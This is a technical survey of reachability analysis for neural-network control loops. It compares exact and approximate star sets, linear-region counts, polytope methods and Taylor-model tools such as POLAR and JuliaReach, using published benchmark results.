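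Exactness also applies only to the model being analysed. Tran and colleagues examined their cruise controller with a linear plant and with a nonlinear one that adds a small friction term. They proved the loop safe for three of six ranges of the lead car's initial speed with the linear plant, but found violations in all six when they included friction. An exact reachable set of the linear loop would not have shown those violations, because they come from the friction term.

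Star sets are still used for loops with linear plants. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues extend them to compute the probability of a violation, but still describe the exact version as computationally demanding because it explores every path. Researchers have also tried to shorten the list of stars. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* already included an approximate method that keeps a single star throughout the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the exact set but stores it as one hybrid zonotope, which uses factors restricted to -1 and 1 to encode the choices that a list of stars would enumerate.

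## How many pieces exact analysis produces

In the emergency braking loop, exact splitting produced far fewer stars than the worst case allows, mainly because most combinations of on and off neurons do not occur at any state.

An activation pattern is one such combination, and the inputs that share it form an activation region. A linear region is a connected set on which the network is a single linear function plus a constant, and it can contain several activation regions. For example, if every neuron in some layer is off, the output is constant whatever the earlier neurons do. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually very close. A program that splits only at unstable neurons produces one star for each activation region that the initial set overlaps.

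### One layer

In a single layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat surface, which in the plane is a line. The k-th line crosses at most k - 1 earlier lines. They divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, the figure given in the last section. In n dimensions, N neurons make at most

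C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. Thomas Zaslavsky proved this in 1975. A layer with random weights normally reaches the maximum, because its surfaces are in general position, meaning that shifting them slightly does not change the number of regions.

| Dimensions | 20 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 5,051 |
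| 6 | 60,460 | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 12 | 910,596 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All patterns | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The relevant dimension is that of the initial set. If only two of a plant's twelve state variables are uncertain at the start and the plant has no disturbances, the first row applies. If all twelve are uncertain, 20 neurons can produce most of their possible patterns.

### Control steps as layers

Vincent and Schwager (2022) point out in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that applying a network T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies joined end to end. A loop with a linear plant can be treated the same way, because the plant adds only linear terms between the copies and creates no switching surfaces. Results about deep networks are therefore relevant to control loops.

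The simplest of these results extends the one-layer bound. Suppose the controller has one layer of 20 neurons and the plant has two state variables. The first step produces at most 211 pieces. Because the loop maps each piece linearly, the next copy of the network can cut each one into at most 211 pieces again, so there are at most 211^T after T steps. For ten steps this is 1.7 × 10²³, which is far below the 2²⁰⁰ (1.6 × 10⁶⁰) given by counting activation patterns alone, but still more pieces than any computer could store.

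*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightened the bound for deep networks by tracking the dimension of each layer's output. If only five neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output there has at most five dimensions, so the next layer can cut it into fewer pieces. For two layers of 20 neurons and twelve inputs, this lowers the bound from 8.3 × 10¹¹ to 5.9 × 10¹¹. With two inputs the bound stays the same, because 20 neurons are too many for the restriction to matter.

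### Folding

No bound much lower than 211^T can hold for every loop of this size, because Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) constructed networks that come close to it in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer of these networks folds its input like a sheet of paper, so many regions land on top of each other. Any cut a later layer makes in the folded sheet then appears in all of them.

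A layer of ten neurons can fold an interval into ten segments, mapping each onto the whole interval. Twenty neurons can do this in both coordinates of a square, folding it into 100 cells. With ten layers of 20 neurons, the construction gives at least 100⁹ × 211, or 2.1 × 10²⁰, regions. This is about 830 times fewer than the upper bound, but the number still grows exponentially with depth.

The construction also works in a loop, because every layer can make the same fold with the same weights. The smallest example is the loop x′ = 1 - 2|x| from the last section. It folds an interval in two at each step, which is why the number of stars doubled.

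### Random and trained networks

Networks like these need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that if the weights are random, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however many layers they form. Their other 2019 paper extends this to n dimensions. For a large enough cube of inputs, the average number of activation regions is at most

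volume × (K N)ⁿ / n!

when N is at least n. The constant K depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how concentrated their biases are. For the whole input space, a heuristic argument and their experiments suggest about Nⁿ/n! regions. A network with five layers of 20 neurons and two inputs would then have about 5,000, whereas the layer-by-layer bound allows 4.2 × 10¹¹.

As the input moves along a line, a neuron cuts the line wherever the weighted sum it receives crosses its threshold. It makes many cuts only if the sum swings back and forth across the threshold many times, which requires either steep slopes or a threshold placed exactly where the swings overlap. Random weights seldom produce either, so on average each neuron adds a roughly constant number of cuts instead of multiplying the existing ones.

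Hanin and Rolnick illustrate this with Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth network, which has 2ⁿ teeth but only 3n + 4 neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change cannot remove any region, since each has some volume. Both observations are correct, but a folding network may tolerate only tiny changes.

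Training did not change the counts much either. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where having many regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training, and the count after training was within a small constant factor of this. This result is empirical, since K could in principle grow during training. Their other experiments used image classifiers, so they did not test networks trained for control.

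### Repeated weights

The theorem assumes that no two neurons share weights, and that each bias is still random when all the others are known. A control loop violates both assumptions because it repeats the same controller, so the first copy determines every other copy exactly. If the formula still held for T copies, a loop with 20 neurons, two state variables and ten steps would produce about 200²/2 = 20,000 pieces instead of 1.7 × 10²³, and exact analysis would be practical for many small loops.

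The slopes are also a problem, because if a loop stretches distances by a factor s at each step, the slopes after T steps are of order s^T, and no single K works for all T. The effect is large in the loop x′ = 1 - 1.9|x|, a slightly altered version of the folding example. If the state starts in [-1, 1], it stays between -0.9 and 1 after the first step. After 20 steps, every piece has a slope of magnitude 1.9²⁰, so the lengths of the pieces' images add up to 2 × 1.9²⁰. Each image is at most 1.9 long, so there must be at least 2 × 1.9¹⁹, or about 396,000, pieces. The original loop has 1,048,576. A random network with the same number of neurons, 40, would have about 40 regions along a line.

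The changed weight barely slows the growth here because every copy has the same change and still folds the interval. So the sensitivity of Telgarsky's network to noise is weak evidence that exponential growth is rare in loops.

Contraction has the opposite effect. Suppose a loop halves every state's distance to its resting point at each step, the initial set lies within 1 unit of that point, and the nearest switching surface is 0.01 away from it. After seven steps, all states are within 0.008 of the resting point, and no neuron can split them again. Designers usually want a controller to bring the plant to a target, so many useful loops probably contract eventually, though they may stretch the set early on. The argument also fails if the resting point lies on a switching surface.

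*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists later extensions of the average-case results to inputs on a data manifold and to maxout networks, which use a different activation function. Neither extension covers repeated weights.

### Counts for collision-avoidance networks

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, counted the pieces for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has five inputs and 300 neurons. Their method describes each polytope by its face lattice, which lists all the polytope's faces, including corners and edges, and records which faces contain which. A neuron splits a polytope that has corners on both sides of the neuron's switching surface, so the program can test for a split by checking the corners, without solving a linear program. It then builds the two pieces from the faces that the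 surface crosses.

This is fast in five dimensions, where a box has 243 faces, counting the box itself. In twelve dimensions, a box has 531,441 faces, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure becomes complicated for high-dimensional polytopes.

The table gives the number of pieces for three safety properties, each of which specifies its own input range. The medians are over the 45 networks.

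| Property | Fewest pieces | Median | Most pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,810 | 341,409 | 1,295,596 |
| 3 | 88 | 1,305 | 70,631 |
| 4 | 157 | 1,462 | 19,143 |

All these counts are tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns and well below the 2 × 10¹⁰ regions that Nⁿ/n! gives, though that estimate is for the whole input space. Property 1 covers a large range of inputs, and its median count is about 260 times that of property 3. On property 3, one network has 800 times as many pieces as another with the same number of neurons. Neuron counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how much work an exact analysis will take.

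On property 3, the face lattice program took 511 seconds for all 45 networks, while the exact star program took 7,457 seconds on the same eight processors. On property 1, the star program exceeded the five-hour limit per network on 31 networks.

Counts can also depend on the program. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for one network on property 3, whereas Yang and colleagues obtained 326 with both methods. The needless splits described in the last section may explain the difference. Dividing the input range in advance to use several processors also inflates the count, because the dividing lines cut through regions that would otherwise be single pieces. Yang and colleagues divided the input range into 1,024 subsets for three single-layer networks with two inputs. One of these networks, with 500 neurons, produced 4,339 pieces, and the division alone guaranteed at least 1,024.

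### Counts for loops

RPM, the program by Vincent and Schwager, explores regions one at a time instead of working through the layers:

1. Pick a starting point, evaluate the network there and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the region, and use linear programs to remove the redundant ones.
3. Cross each remaining face by switching the neurons responsible for it, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring region.
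4. Repeat for every new region until none are left.

The program can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. On two unsafe ACAS Xu networks, it stopped after 0.01 seconds, while the face lattice method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two safe networks, where it had to visit every region, it took about twice as long as the face lattice method.

Vincent and Schwager also counted regions over several time steps. They trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict the next state of a van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. The network replaces the plant, and there is no controller. The network has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten. The formula for random networks would give 800 and 80,000, so it is roughly right here, even though the ten-step network repeats the same weights.

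Two counts are not enough to determine how the number of regions grows. If it grows as a power of the number of steps, the exponent is about 2.1, close to the 2 that the random formula predicts. If it grows exponentially, the factor is about 1.73 per step. After 50 steps, power-law growth would give about a million regions and exponential growth about 10¹⁴.

Yang and colleagues tested four networks, each with three inputs, that represent a controller and a plant model unrolled over time. They limited each run to ten hours.

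| Layers | Neurons | Pieces | Face lattices (seconds) | Exact stars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 | 1,824 |
| 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 | 1,690 |
| 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 | Timed out |
| 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 | Timed out |

The rows of this table cannot all describe the same loop run for more steps from the same initial set. Adding a step can split pieces but cannot merge them, so the count could not fall from 462,833 to 236,062, as it does in the last two rows. The table does show that exact analysis of an unrolled loop with thousands of neurons can be feasible when there are only three inputs.

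There is therefore little evidence on how the number of pieces grows over time. The braking study followed a single loop from a small initial set, and its rising star counts are consistent with several growth rates. The oscillator experiment gives counts at two times, and the unrolled networks give separate totals. None of the experiments varies the initial set, the state dimension and the contraction rate one at a time, so the effect of each on a trained loop has to be inferred from the geometry and from single networks.

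Even one step can be difficult to analyse. Vincent and Schwager also analysed an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. They combined a model of the camera, the controller and a learned model of the aircraft's motion into one network. This network has only two state variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading, but it has 93,298 regions for one 0.2-second step, and finding them took 44 hours.

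To compute which states settle at a resting point, Vincent and Schwager worked back 51 steps from a small set around each of the two stable resting points. They reused the regions of a single step each time, rather than joining 51 copies of the network, and merged the polytopes into as few as possible after each step. The final sets consisted of 13,805 polytopes, fewer than the number of regions in one step.

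## Replacing many star sets by one, 2018 to 2026

Merging polytopes after each step shortens the list, but the program still has to compute every piece first. It can avoid this by enclosing both branches of an unstable neuron in one convex set, so that a star never splits. Tran and colleagues published this approximate star method in 2019 alongside the exact one. The approximate method is now the default in NNV, according to the tool's *reachOptions Reference*.

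### The triangle

Suppose the input x of a neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of y = ReLU(x) over this range consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest convex set containing both is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x - l) / (u - l)

The program adds one new variable to the star for the neuron's output y, together with these three inequalities.

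The triangle has an area of -lu/2, while the zonotope's band for the same neuron has an area of -lu. For l = -1 and u = 1, the areas are 0.5 and 1. The band also allows negative outputs, which the triangle excludes. DeepPoly, another method that NNV offers, keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower lines, so its area here is also 1.

In the opening section's example, a single neuron adds ReLU(x₁) to the second coordinate of a square. The approximate star describes the next state as (α₁, α₂ + α₃), where α₃ is the neuron's output. This star is the convex hull of the two pieces of the exact set, and its area is 4.5, compared with 4 for the exact set.

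The triangle fits less well when a neuron combines several coordinates. For example, the input x₁ + x₂ ranges from -2 to 2 over the same square. At the corner (1, -1) the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1. The convex hull of the true input-output pairs allows only 0 there.

These errors build up over layers. Tran and colleagues searched for the largest change to every pixel of one handwritten digit that each method could prove harmless. On two single-layer networks, the zonotope, DeepPoly and the approximate star certified the same change. On a two-layer network, the approximate star certified 0.0089 and the zonotope 0.0072. The exact method timed out on all three networks. On a five-layer network with 140 neurons, the approximate star certified 0.0048, while the exact method reached at least 0.0058 before it ran out of memory.

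### One long description

For a network with N neurons, the star gains at most N variables and 3N inequalities, whereas exact splitting could produce 2^N stars. In a loop, the star grows this way at every control step. If a plant has six state variables and no disturbances, and its controller has 20 unstable neurons at each step, then after 50 steps the star has 6 + 50 × 20 = 1,006 variables and 12 + 50 × 60 = 3,012 inequalities.

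A zonotope for the same loop would have 1,006 generators and take about 6,000 numbers to store. The star's inequalities can take another 3 million numbers, because each new inequality may involve every earlier variable. Finding the ranges of the unstable neurons requires solving 40 linear programs per step. Each program has about a thousand variables by the end, so later steps take longer. Tran and colleagues observed the same slowdown from layer to layer within a single network.

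A single star with many variables and inequalities can still be far smaller than a list of exact stars. The loop x′ = 1 - 2|x| produced 1,048,576 exact stars in 20 steps. A single approximate star with 41 variables and 122 inequalities gives the same reachable set, the interval from -1 to 1.

### Simplifying between steps

The table compares several ways of storing the set from the one-neuron example after one step.

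| Set | Variables | Inequalities | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact stars | 2 each | 5 each | 4 |
| Approximate star | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Convex hull of the two exact stars | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Zonotope | 3 | Bounds only | 5 |
| Box | 2 | Bounds only | 6 |

Enclosing a star in a box takes two linear programs per state variable, so the star with 1,006 variables needs only 12 linear programs. The next step then starts with six variables again. The box has no slanted faces, so it loses any relation between the state variables. It also loses the link to the starting states.

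A zonotope can keep some of the slant if the program replaces the triangle with the zonotope band, which preserves part of the link between α₁ and α₃. If the program instead drops the star's inequalities and keeps only the range of each variable, α₃ can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever α₁ is, and the result in the example is the box. The zonotope from the band has an area of 5 in the table, which is smaller than the box, but it extends below the box, down to -1.5, because the band allows negative outputs. It also keeps one generator per unstable neuron, so it needs order reduction later.

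A convex hull fills in only the dents and gaps between the pieces, but it loses the record of which piece each state came from. The program can write every point in the hull of several stars as a weighted average of one point from each star. This requires the variables and inequalities of all the stars, plus variables for the weights. The next step therefore handles one set instead of many, but its linear programs are as large as all the old ones combined. In the example, the approximate star describes the same hull with fewer variables and inequalities.

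Another option is to simplify less often. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguish "concrete" analysis, which draws a box after every step, from "symbolic" analysis, which encodes several steps in one optimisation problem. Both papers report that drawing a box after every step can give coarse results. Symbolic analysis avoids some of this over-approximation, but its main difficulty, according to *Polyhedral Enclosures*, is scalability.

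### Solving fewer linear programs

Relaxed stars reduce the time spent on linear programs instead of shortening the star. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, let the user choose what percentage of the linear programs to solve. For the remaining neurons, the method estimates the input range from the ranges of the individual variables. NNV solves all the linear programs at a relaxation factor of 0 and none at a factor of 1.

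An estimated range still contains the true one, so the result is a valid enclosure. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set. The program discards precision about l and u, and wider ranges give larger triangles.

Skipping a linear program can also lengthen the star's description. In the earlier example of a neuron with input 1.5 + α₁ + α₂, only a linear program could show that the neuron was stable. Without it, the neuron adds a variable and three inequalities that the star doesn't need.

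*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off on networks that classify graphs. The table gives the number of graphs for which the paper proves that small input changes cannot alter the classification. The ENZYMES and PROTEINS datasets contain protein structures, and IEEE-24 is a model power grid.

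| Test and size of change | Proved, factor 0 | Proved, factor 0.9 | Seconds per graph, factor 0 | Seconds per graph, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, 0.005 | 45 of 81 | 44 | 8.00 | 0.99 |
| ENZYMES, 0.01 | 9 of 81 | 6 | 24.73 | 2.84 |
| PROTEINS, 0.02 | 139 of 167 | 136 | 16.53 | 2.18 |
| IEEE-24, 0.02 | 85 of 100 | 85 | 1.46 | 0.15 |

Solving only a few linear programs made the analysis eight to ten times faster and usually lost few proofs. But on ENZYMES with changes of 0.01, the approximate star was already close to its limit, and relaxing it lost a third of the proofs. These networks have only a few layers. In a control loop, the wider ranges would carry over from step to step, so the loss could be greater.

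### Polytopes with chosen faces

A box has faces in 2n fixed directions. A polytope with other directions can follow a slanted set more closely, if the program knows which directions to use. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* derives them from the weights of the network and the matrices of the plant:

1. Start with the face directions of the current polytope, written as the rows of a matrix C.
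2. For a layer with weight matrix W, replace C by CW†, where W† is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, add pairs of faces that confine the outputs to the subspace they can reach.
3. For each ReLU, add a face that excludes negative outputs.
4. Delete one of any two directions whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.98, which means that they are less than about 11.5 degrees apart.

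The last step keeps the number of faces from growing with every layer. It limits a polytope in the plane to 31 faces, although the limit is much higher in six dimensions. Dents in the original set are lost, as is any slant that the remaining directions do not capture.

The program then moves each face inwards until it almost touches the reachable set. For step k, it joins k copies of the loop into one function and finds how far the state can get in the face's direction from any starting state. It finds this maximum by repeatedly dividing the initial box and bounding the function on each part with DeepPoly. The polytope from one step is not the input to the next, so its excess does not compound. However, the function gets longer with each step, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension of the initial set.

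On a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, the program solved 426 of these problems for 12 control steps in 214 seconds. The method of Everett and colleagues, with a search guided by simulations, took 19 seconds for 12 directions per step. A variant that divides the initial set uniformly had not finished after 27 hours. In the paper's plots, the adaptive polytopes still fit the sampled states tightly at the last step, but the initial set extends at most 0.05 from its centre in any variable, and the paper gives no figure for the excess.

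### Exact and approximate stars compared

The 2020 NNV paper by Tran and colleagues tested exact and approximate stars on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using four processor cores. On property 3, exact stars settled all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds, while approximate stars took 52 seconds and settled 29. On property 4, exact stars took 470 seconds, while approximate stars took 19 seconds and settled 32. Zonotopes took at most 5 seconds per property but settled only two networks on property 3 and one on property 4.

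The paper defines the result labels "SAT" as safe and "UNSAT" as unsafe, but then describes the 29 and 32 networks in the "UNSAT" column as proved safe. The definitions must be reversed, since an over-approximation that overlaps the unsafe region does not prove a violation. For each property, 42 networks are therefore safe and three are unsafe.

The paper also lists the number of exact stars for each network, which shows where the approximation works. The table groups the 42 safe networks for property 3 by that number.

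| Exact stars per network | Safe networks | Proved with one approximate star | Total time for exact stars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,800 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| 1,800 to 8,000 | 13 | 9 | 172 |
| Over 8,000 | 9 | 0 | 1,117 |

The approximate method succeeded mostly on networks that the exact star method already handled quickly, and it failed on all the networks that took the exact method longest. Running the approximate method first, then the exact method only on the 16 networks left unsettled, would have taken about 1,220 seconds, just 11% less than using the exact method throughout.

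DeepPoly proved three of the nine hardest networks safe, although the approximate star should always be at least as tight because it keeps an extra inequality for each neuron. Some of the approximate star's failures may therefore come from the implementation rather than from the triangle relaxation, which makes this evidence less certain.

In the same paper's cruise-control test, which kept one box per step, NNV took just under 10 seconds with the linear plant for each of the three speed ranges it proved safe, and 18 to 19 seconds for each unsafe one. When the computed set overlapped the unsafe region, NNV ran up to 1,000 random simulations to look for a real violation, which probably explains the extra time. With friction, which makes the plant nonlinear, each range took 278 to 372 seconds, about 23 times as long on average, so NNV spent most of that time on the plant rather than the network.

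Neither test shows how a single approximate star behaves over many control steps, because the ACAS Xu test has no control loop and the cruise-control test discards the star's shape at every step.

### Splitting some neurons and relaxing others

A program can also split only the neurons that matter most. If it splits 5 of 20 unstable neurons and uses triangles for the rest, it gets at most 32 stars, each with 15 new variables, while exact splitting could produce 1,048,576 stars. In a loop, the 32 stars can become 1,024 at the next step unless the program merges them.

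*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, by Tran, Musau and colleagues, describes an early scheme that mixes exact and approximate computation. The program computes exact polytopes until their number exceeds a limit set by the user. It then groups overlapping polytopes, encloses each group in a box and uses interval bounds for the remaining layers. A higher limit brings the result closer to the exact set but takes more computation.

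Later tools use the safety property to decide where to split. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes nnenum, a verifier that combines star sets with coarser zonotope and linear bounds but remains complete for ReLU networks. In a bachelor's thesis, Link starts with approximate stars and switches to exact computation where the approximation introduces apparent violations. α,β-CROWN starts with linear bounds and splits only the cases that remain inconclusive. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once on a graphics processor.

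Splitting a neuron removes the error of its triangle on both branches, so the choice of neuron matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the scalability of such methods depends on this choice. The triangle's area is only a rough guide to which neuron to split. A neuron with inputs from -2 to 2 has a triangle four times as large as one with inputs from -1 to 1, but splitting it achieves nothing if later layers give its output a weight of zero.

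## Taylor models in neural control loops, 2019 to 2026

Splitting sets at switching surfaces cannot be exact for a controller whose neurons apply tanh or the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), because no finite number of linear pieces can equal these smooth curves. A nonlinear plant also bends the set between control steps. Taylor models can handle the plant's nonlinear dynamics, so researchers tried to propagate them through the controller as well. The control input then becomes a polynomial in the same variables as the state, which preserves how the input depends on the state.

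*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this link matters for a nonlinear plant with two state variables and a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh neurons. When the program passed on only the interval of possible control inputs, the computed sets grew too large to be useful within 25 steps. When it used a polynomial for the controller instead, it proved that the loop reaches its target after 35 steps.

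Networks are difficult for Taylor models because every neuron with a curved activation function adds a remainder, and the next layer's weights combine these remainders. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, each with a remainder of ±r, and the next layer's weights all have magnitude 0.3. In interval arithmetic, each neuron there receives a remainder of ±6r. After three such layers it is ±216r, unless the flat parts of the activation functions shrink it. Another problem is that ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. Expanding it at 0.1 gives the polynomial x, which is wrong for every negative input.

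An early method treated the network as part of the plant, which avoided polynomials for the neurons. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, used the fact that the sigmoid function solves the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 - σ) to turn the whole loop into a hybrid system, which switches between sets of differential equations. They could then analyse it with existing tools. The hybrid system can become too large to analyse, and the conversion does not work for ReLU. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) combined Taylor models of the plant with a separate polynomial approximation of the network, but their method handles only ReLU controllers.

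### One polynomial for the whole network

ReachNN works with any of these activation functions because it needs only the network's outputs, not its derivatives. It fits a Bernstein polynomial, which for a function f of one variable between 0 and 1 is the sum, over i from 0 to k, of

f(i/k) · C(k, i) · xⁱ · (1 - x)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

When there are several state variables, the program evaluates the network on a grid of points covering the current set. To bound the error between those points, it divides the enclosing box into cells, compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell, and takes the largest difference. It then adds the diagonal of a cell multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change.

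The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With L = 10, a box 0.1 wide in every direction and an added term of at most 0.001, two state variables require about 2 million cells, and six would require about 2 × 10²⁰.

Even with two state variables, ReachNN was often slow. On one benchmark with a ReLU controller, it took 3,184 seconds, while Dutta and colleagues' tool, Sherlock, took 41. With a sigmoid controller for the same plant, ReachNN succeeded in 779 seconds, while Verisig failed because its sets grew too large after 22 steps. On another plant, Verisig took 27 seconds and ReachNN 1,467. A later version of ReachNN that used a graphics processor still needed a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory for a plant with four state variables, and took between 19 minutes and almost four hours.

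### Layer by layer

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verisig 2.0*, replaced the hybrid system with Taylor models that pass through the network one layer at a time. Methods of this kind do the following at each layer:

1. Multiply the incoming Taylor models by the layer's weights and add the biases.
2. Bound the range of each neuron's input.
3. Replace the activation function by a polynomial that is accurate over this range, and bound its error.
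4. Substitute the neuron's incoming model into this polynomial, and truncate the result.

This avoids the grid, but each neuron has its own polynomial. With twelve state variables and a degree limit of 4, each polynomial has up to 1,820 terms, so a layer of 64 neurons can have 116,480 coefficients. Without truncation, the degrees would also multiply, since substituting one degree-3 polynomial into another gives degree 9.

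Verisig 2.0 approximates the neurons with Taylor polynomials, so it handles tanh and sigmoid but not ReLU. It controls the remainders with preconditioning and shrink wrapping, two techniques from the analysis of plants. On ten benchmarks, it was up to 21 times faster than one rival tool and up to 268 times faster than another.

These remedies were not enough for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a sigmoid controller of three 64-neuron layers. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) report in *POLAR* that Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three control steps. At the fourth step, the remainders of the controller's output reached 10¹⁵.

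### One Bernstein polynomial per neuron

POLAR also works layer by layer, but can fit a Bernstein polynomial to each neuron's activation function. That function has only one input, so a degree-k polynomial requires k + 1 function values, however many state variables the plant has.

For ReLU, the error is easy to bound exactly. A Bernstein polynomial p of a convex function never falls below the function, and for ReLU the gap between them is widest at the kink, where it equals p(0). The program lowers the polynomial by half this maximum gap and adds a remainder of ±p(0)/2. For inputs between -1 and 1, the degree-2 polynomial is (x + 1)²/4. The gap at zero is 0.25, so the remainder is ±0.125.

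| Degree of the Bernstein polynomial | Remainder for ReLU on [-1, 1] |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.25 |
| 2 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | ±0.094 |
| 16 | ±0.049 |

At degree 1, this is the same band that the zonotope method uses. Raising the degree from 4 to 16 only about halves the remainder, because a smooth polynomial cannot closely follow a sharp corner. The exact bound is still a clear improvement on POLAR's original bound, which relied on sampling. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *POLAR-Express* that, on one ReLU benchmark, their new version of the tool produced tighter sets and cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

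For tanh and sigmoid neurons, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution. It compares them after substitution because the polynomial that is more accurate on its own can then leave the larger remainder. In the paper's example, the more accurate polynomial leaves a remainder of about ±0.047 and the other leaves ±0.025. But the usual rules of Taylor arithmetic give about ±0.026 for the more accurate one, so the real difference in this example seems to be only one or two per cent.

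### Remainders kept as symbols

POLAR's other technique, symbolic remainders, made more difference. Suppose one layer copies a value with a remainder of ±r into two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. Interval arithmetic gives a remainder of ±2r, although the two copies cancel. With symbolic remainders, the program keeps the original interval and multiplies the two layers' matrices before applying them to it, so the remainder is zero.

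In a real network, the program multiplies each layer's weights by the linear coefficients of its neurons' polynomials to get the layer's matrix. The technique then works as it does for plants, with layers in place of time steps, and the program encloses all the stored intervals in a single box at the output.

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on the quadrotor with different degree limits and initial sets. The table shows the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control steps, with both techniques switched on. Running times are in brackets, in seconds.

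| Radius of the initial set | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00012 (231) | 0.000065 (251) | 0.000062 (270) |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 (289) | 0.00022 (287) | 0.00019 (304) |
| 0.2 | Failed | 0.0016 (394) | 0.00081 (396) |
| 0.4 | Failed | Failed | 0.037 (1,271) |

Degree 4 is hardly better than degree 3 for the smallest set, but it halves the remainder for the set with radius 0.2 and is the only degree that works for the largest set. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 raises the maximum number of terms per polynomial from 91 to 1,820, but increases the time for the smallest set by only 17%. Many of the possible terms are probably absent or negligible, and smaller remainders also reduce the work at later steps.

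Without the two techniques, the remainders were about six to eight times as wide in the cases where the analysis finished. Symbolic remainders account for most of the difference. POLAR chose the Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 5% of the neurons, but the analysis of the largest set failed without the Bernstein polynomial.

### Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant

*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) describes JuliaReach, a toolbox written in Julia. The toolbox sends zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant, and converts between the two at every control step.

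A Taylor model with only linear terms describes a zonotope. With n variables and n state coordinates, the zonotope has 2n generators, n of them from the remainder box. If the Taylor model has nonlinear terms, the program first moves them into the remainder. To convert a zonotope with more than 2n generators back to a Taylor model, the program must first reduce it to this form.

Each conversion loses some of the dependencies between variables. For example, the Taylor model (a, a²), with a between -1 and 1, describes a piece of a parabola, which has no area. Since a² lies between 0 and 1, the conversion replaces the curve with a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. The loss matters less for small sets, which are nearly flat. Despite this loss, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all the problems in an annual competition for neural control loops.

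### Linear bounds inside Taylor models

CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the whole controller and inserts them into the plant's Taylor models. The bounds come from CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN. CROWN starts at the network's output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with a line above or below it. The sign of the neuron's weight in the output determines which line CROWN uses. A program that works forwards has to approximate each neuron without knowing this sign.

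*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the same mechanism and explains how to fit the bounds into a Taylor model. CROWN normally returns two linear functions with different slopes, but a Taylor model has only one polynomial. The program therefore requires both bounds to have the same slope a:

a·x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ a·x + b₂

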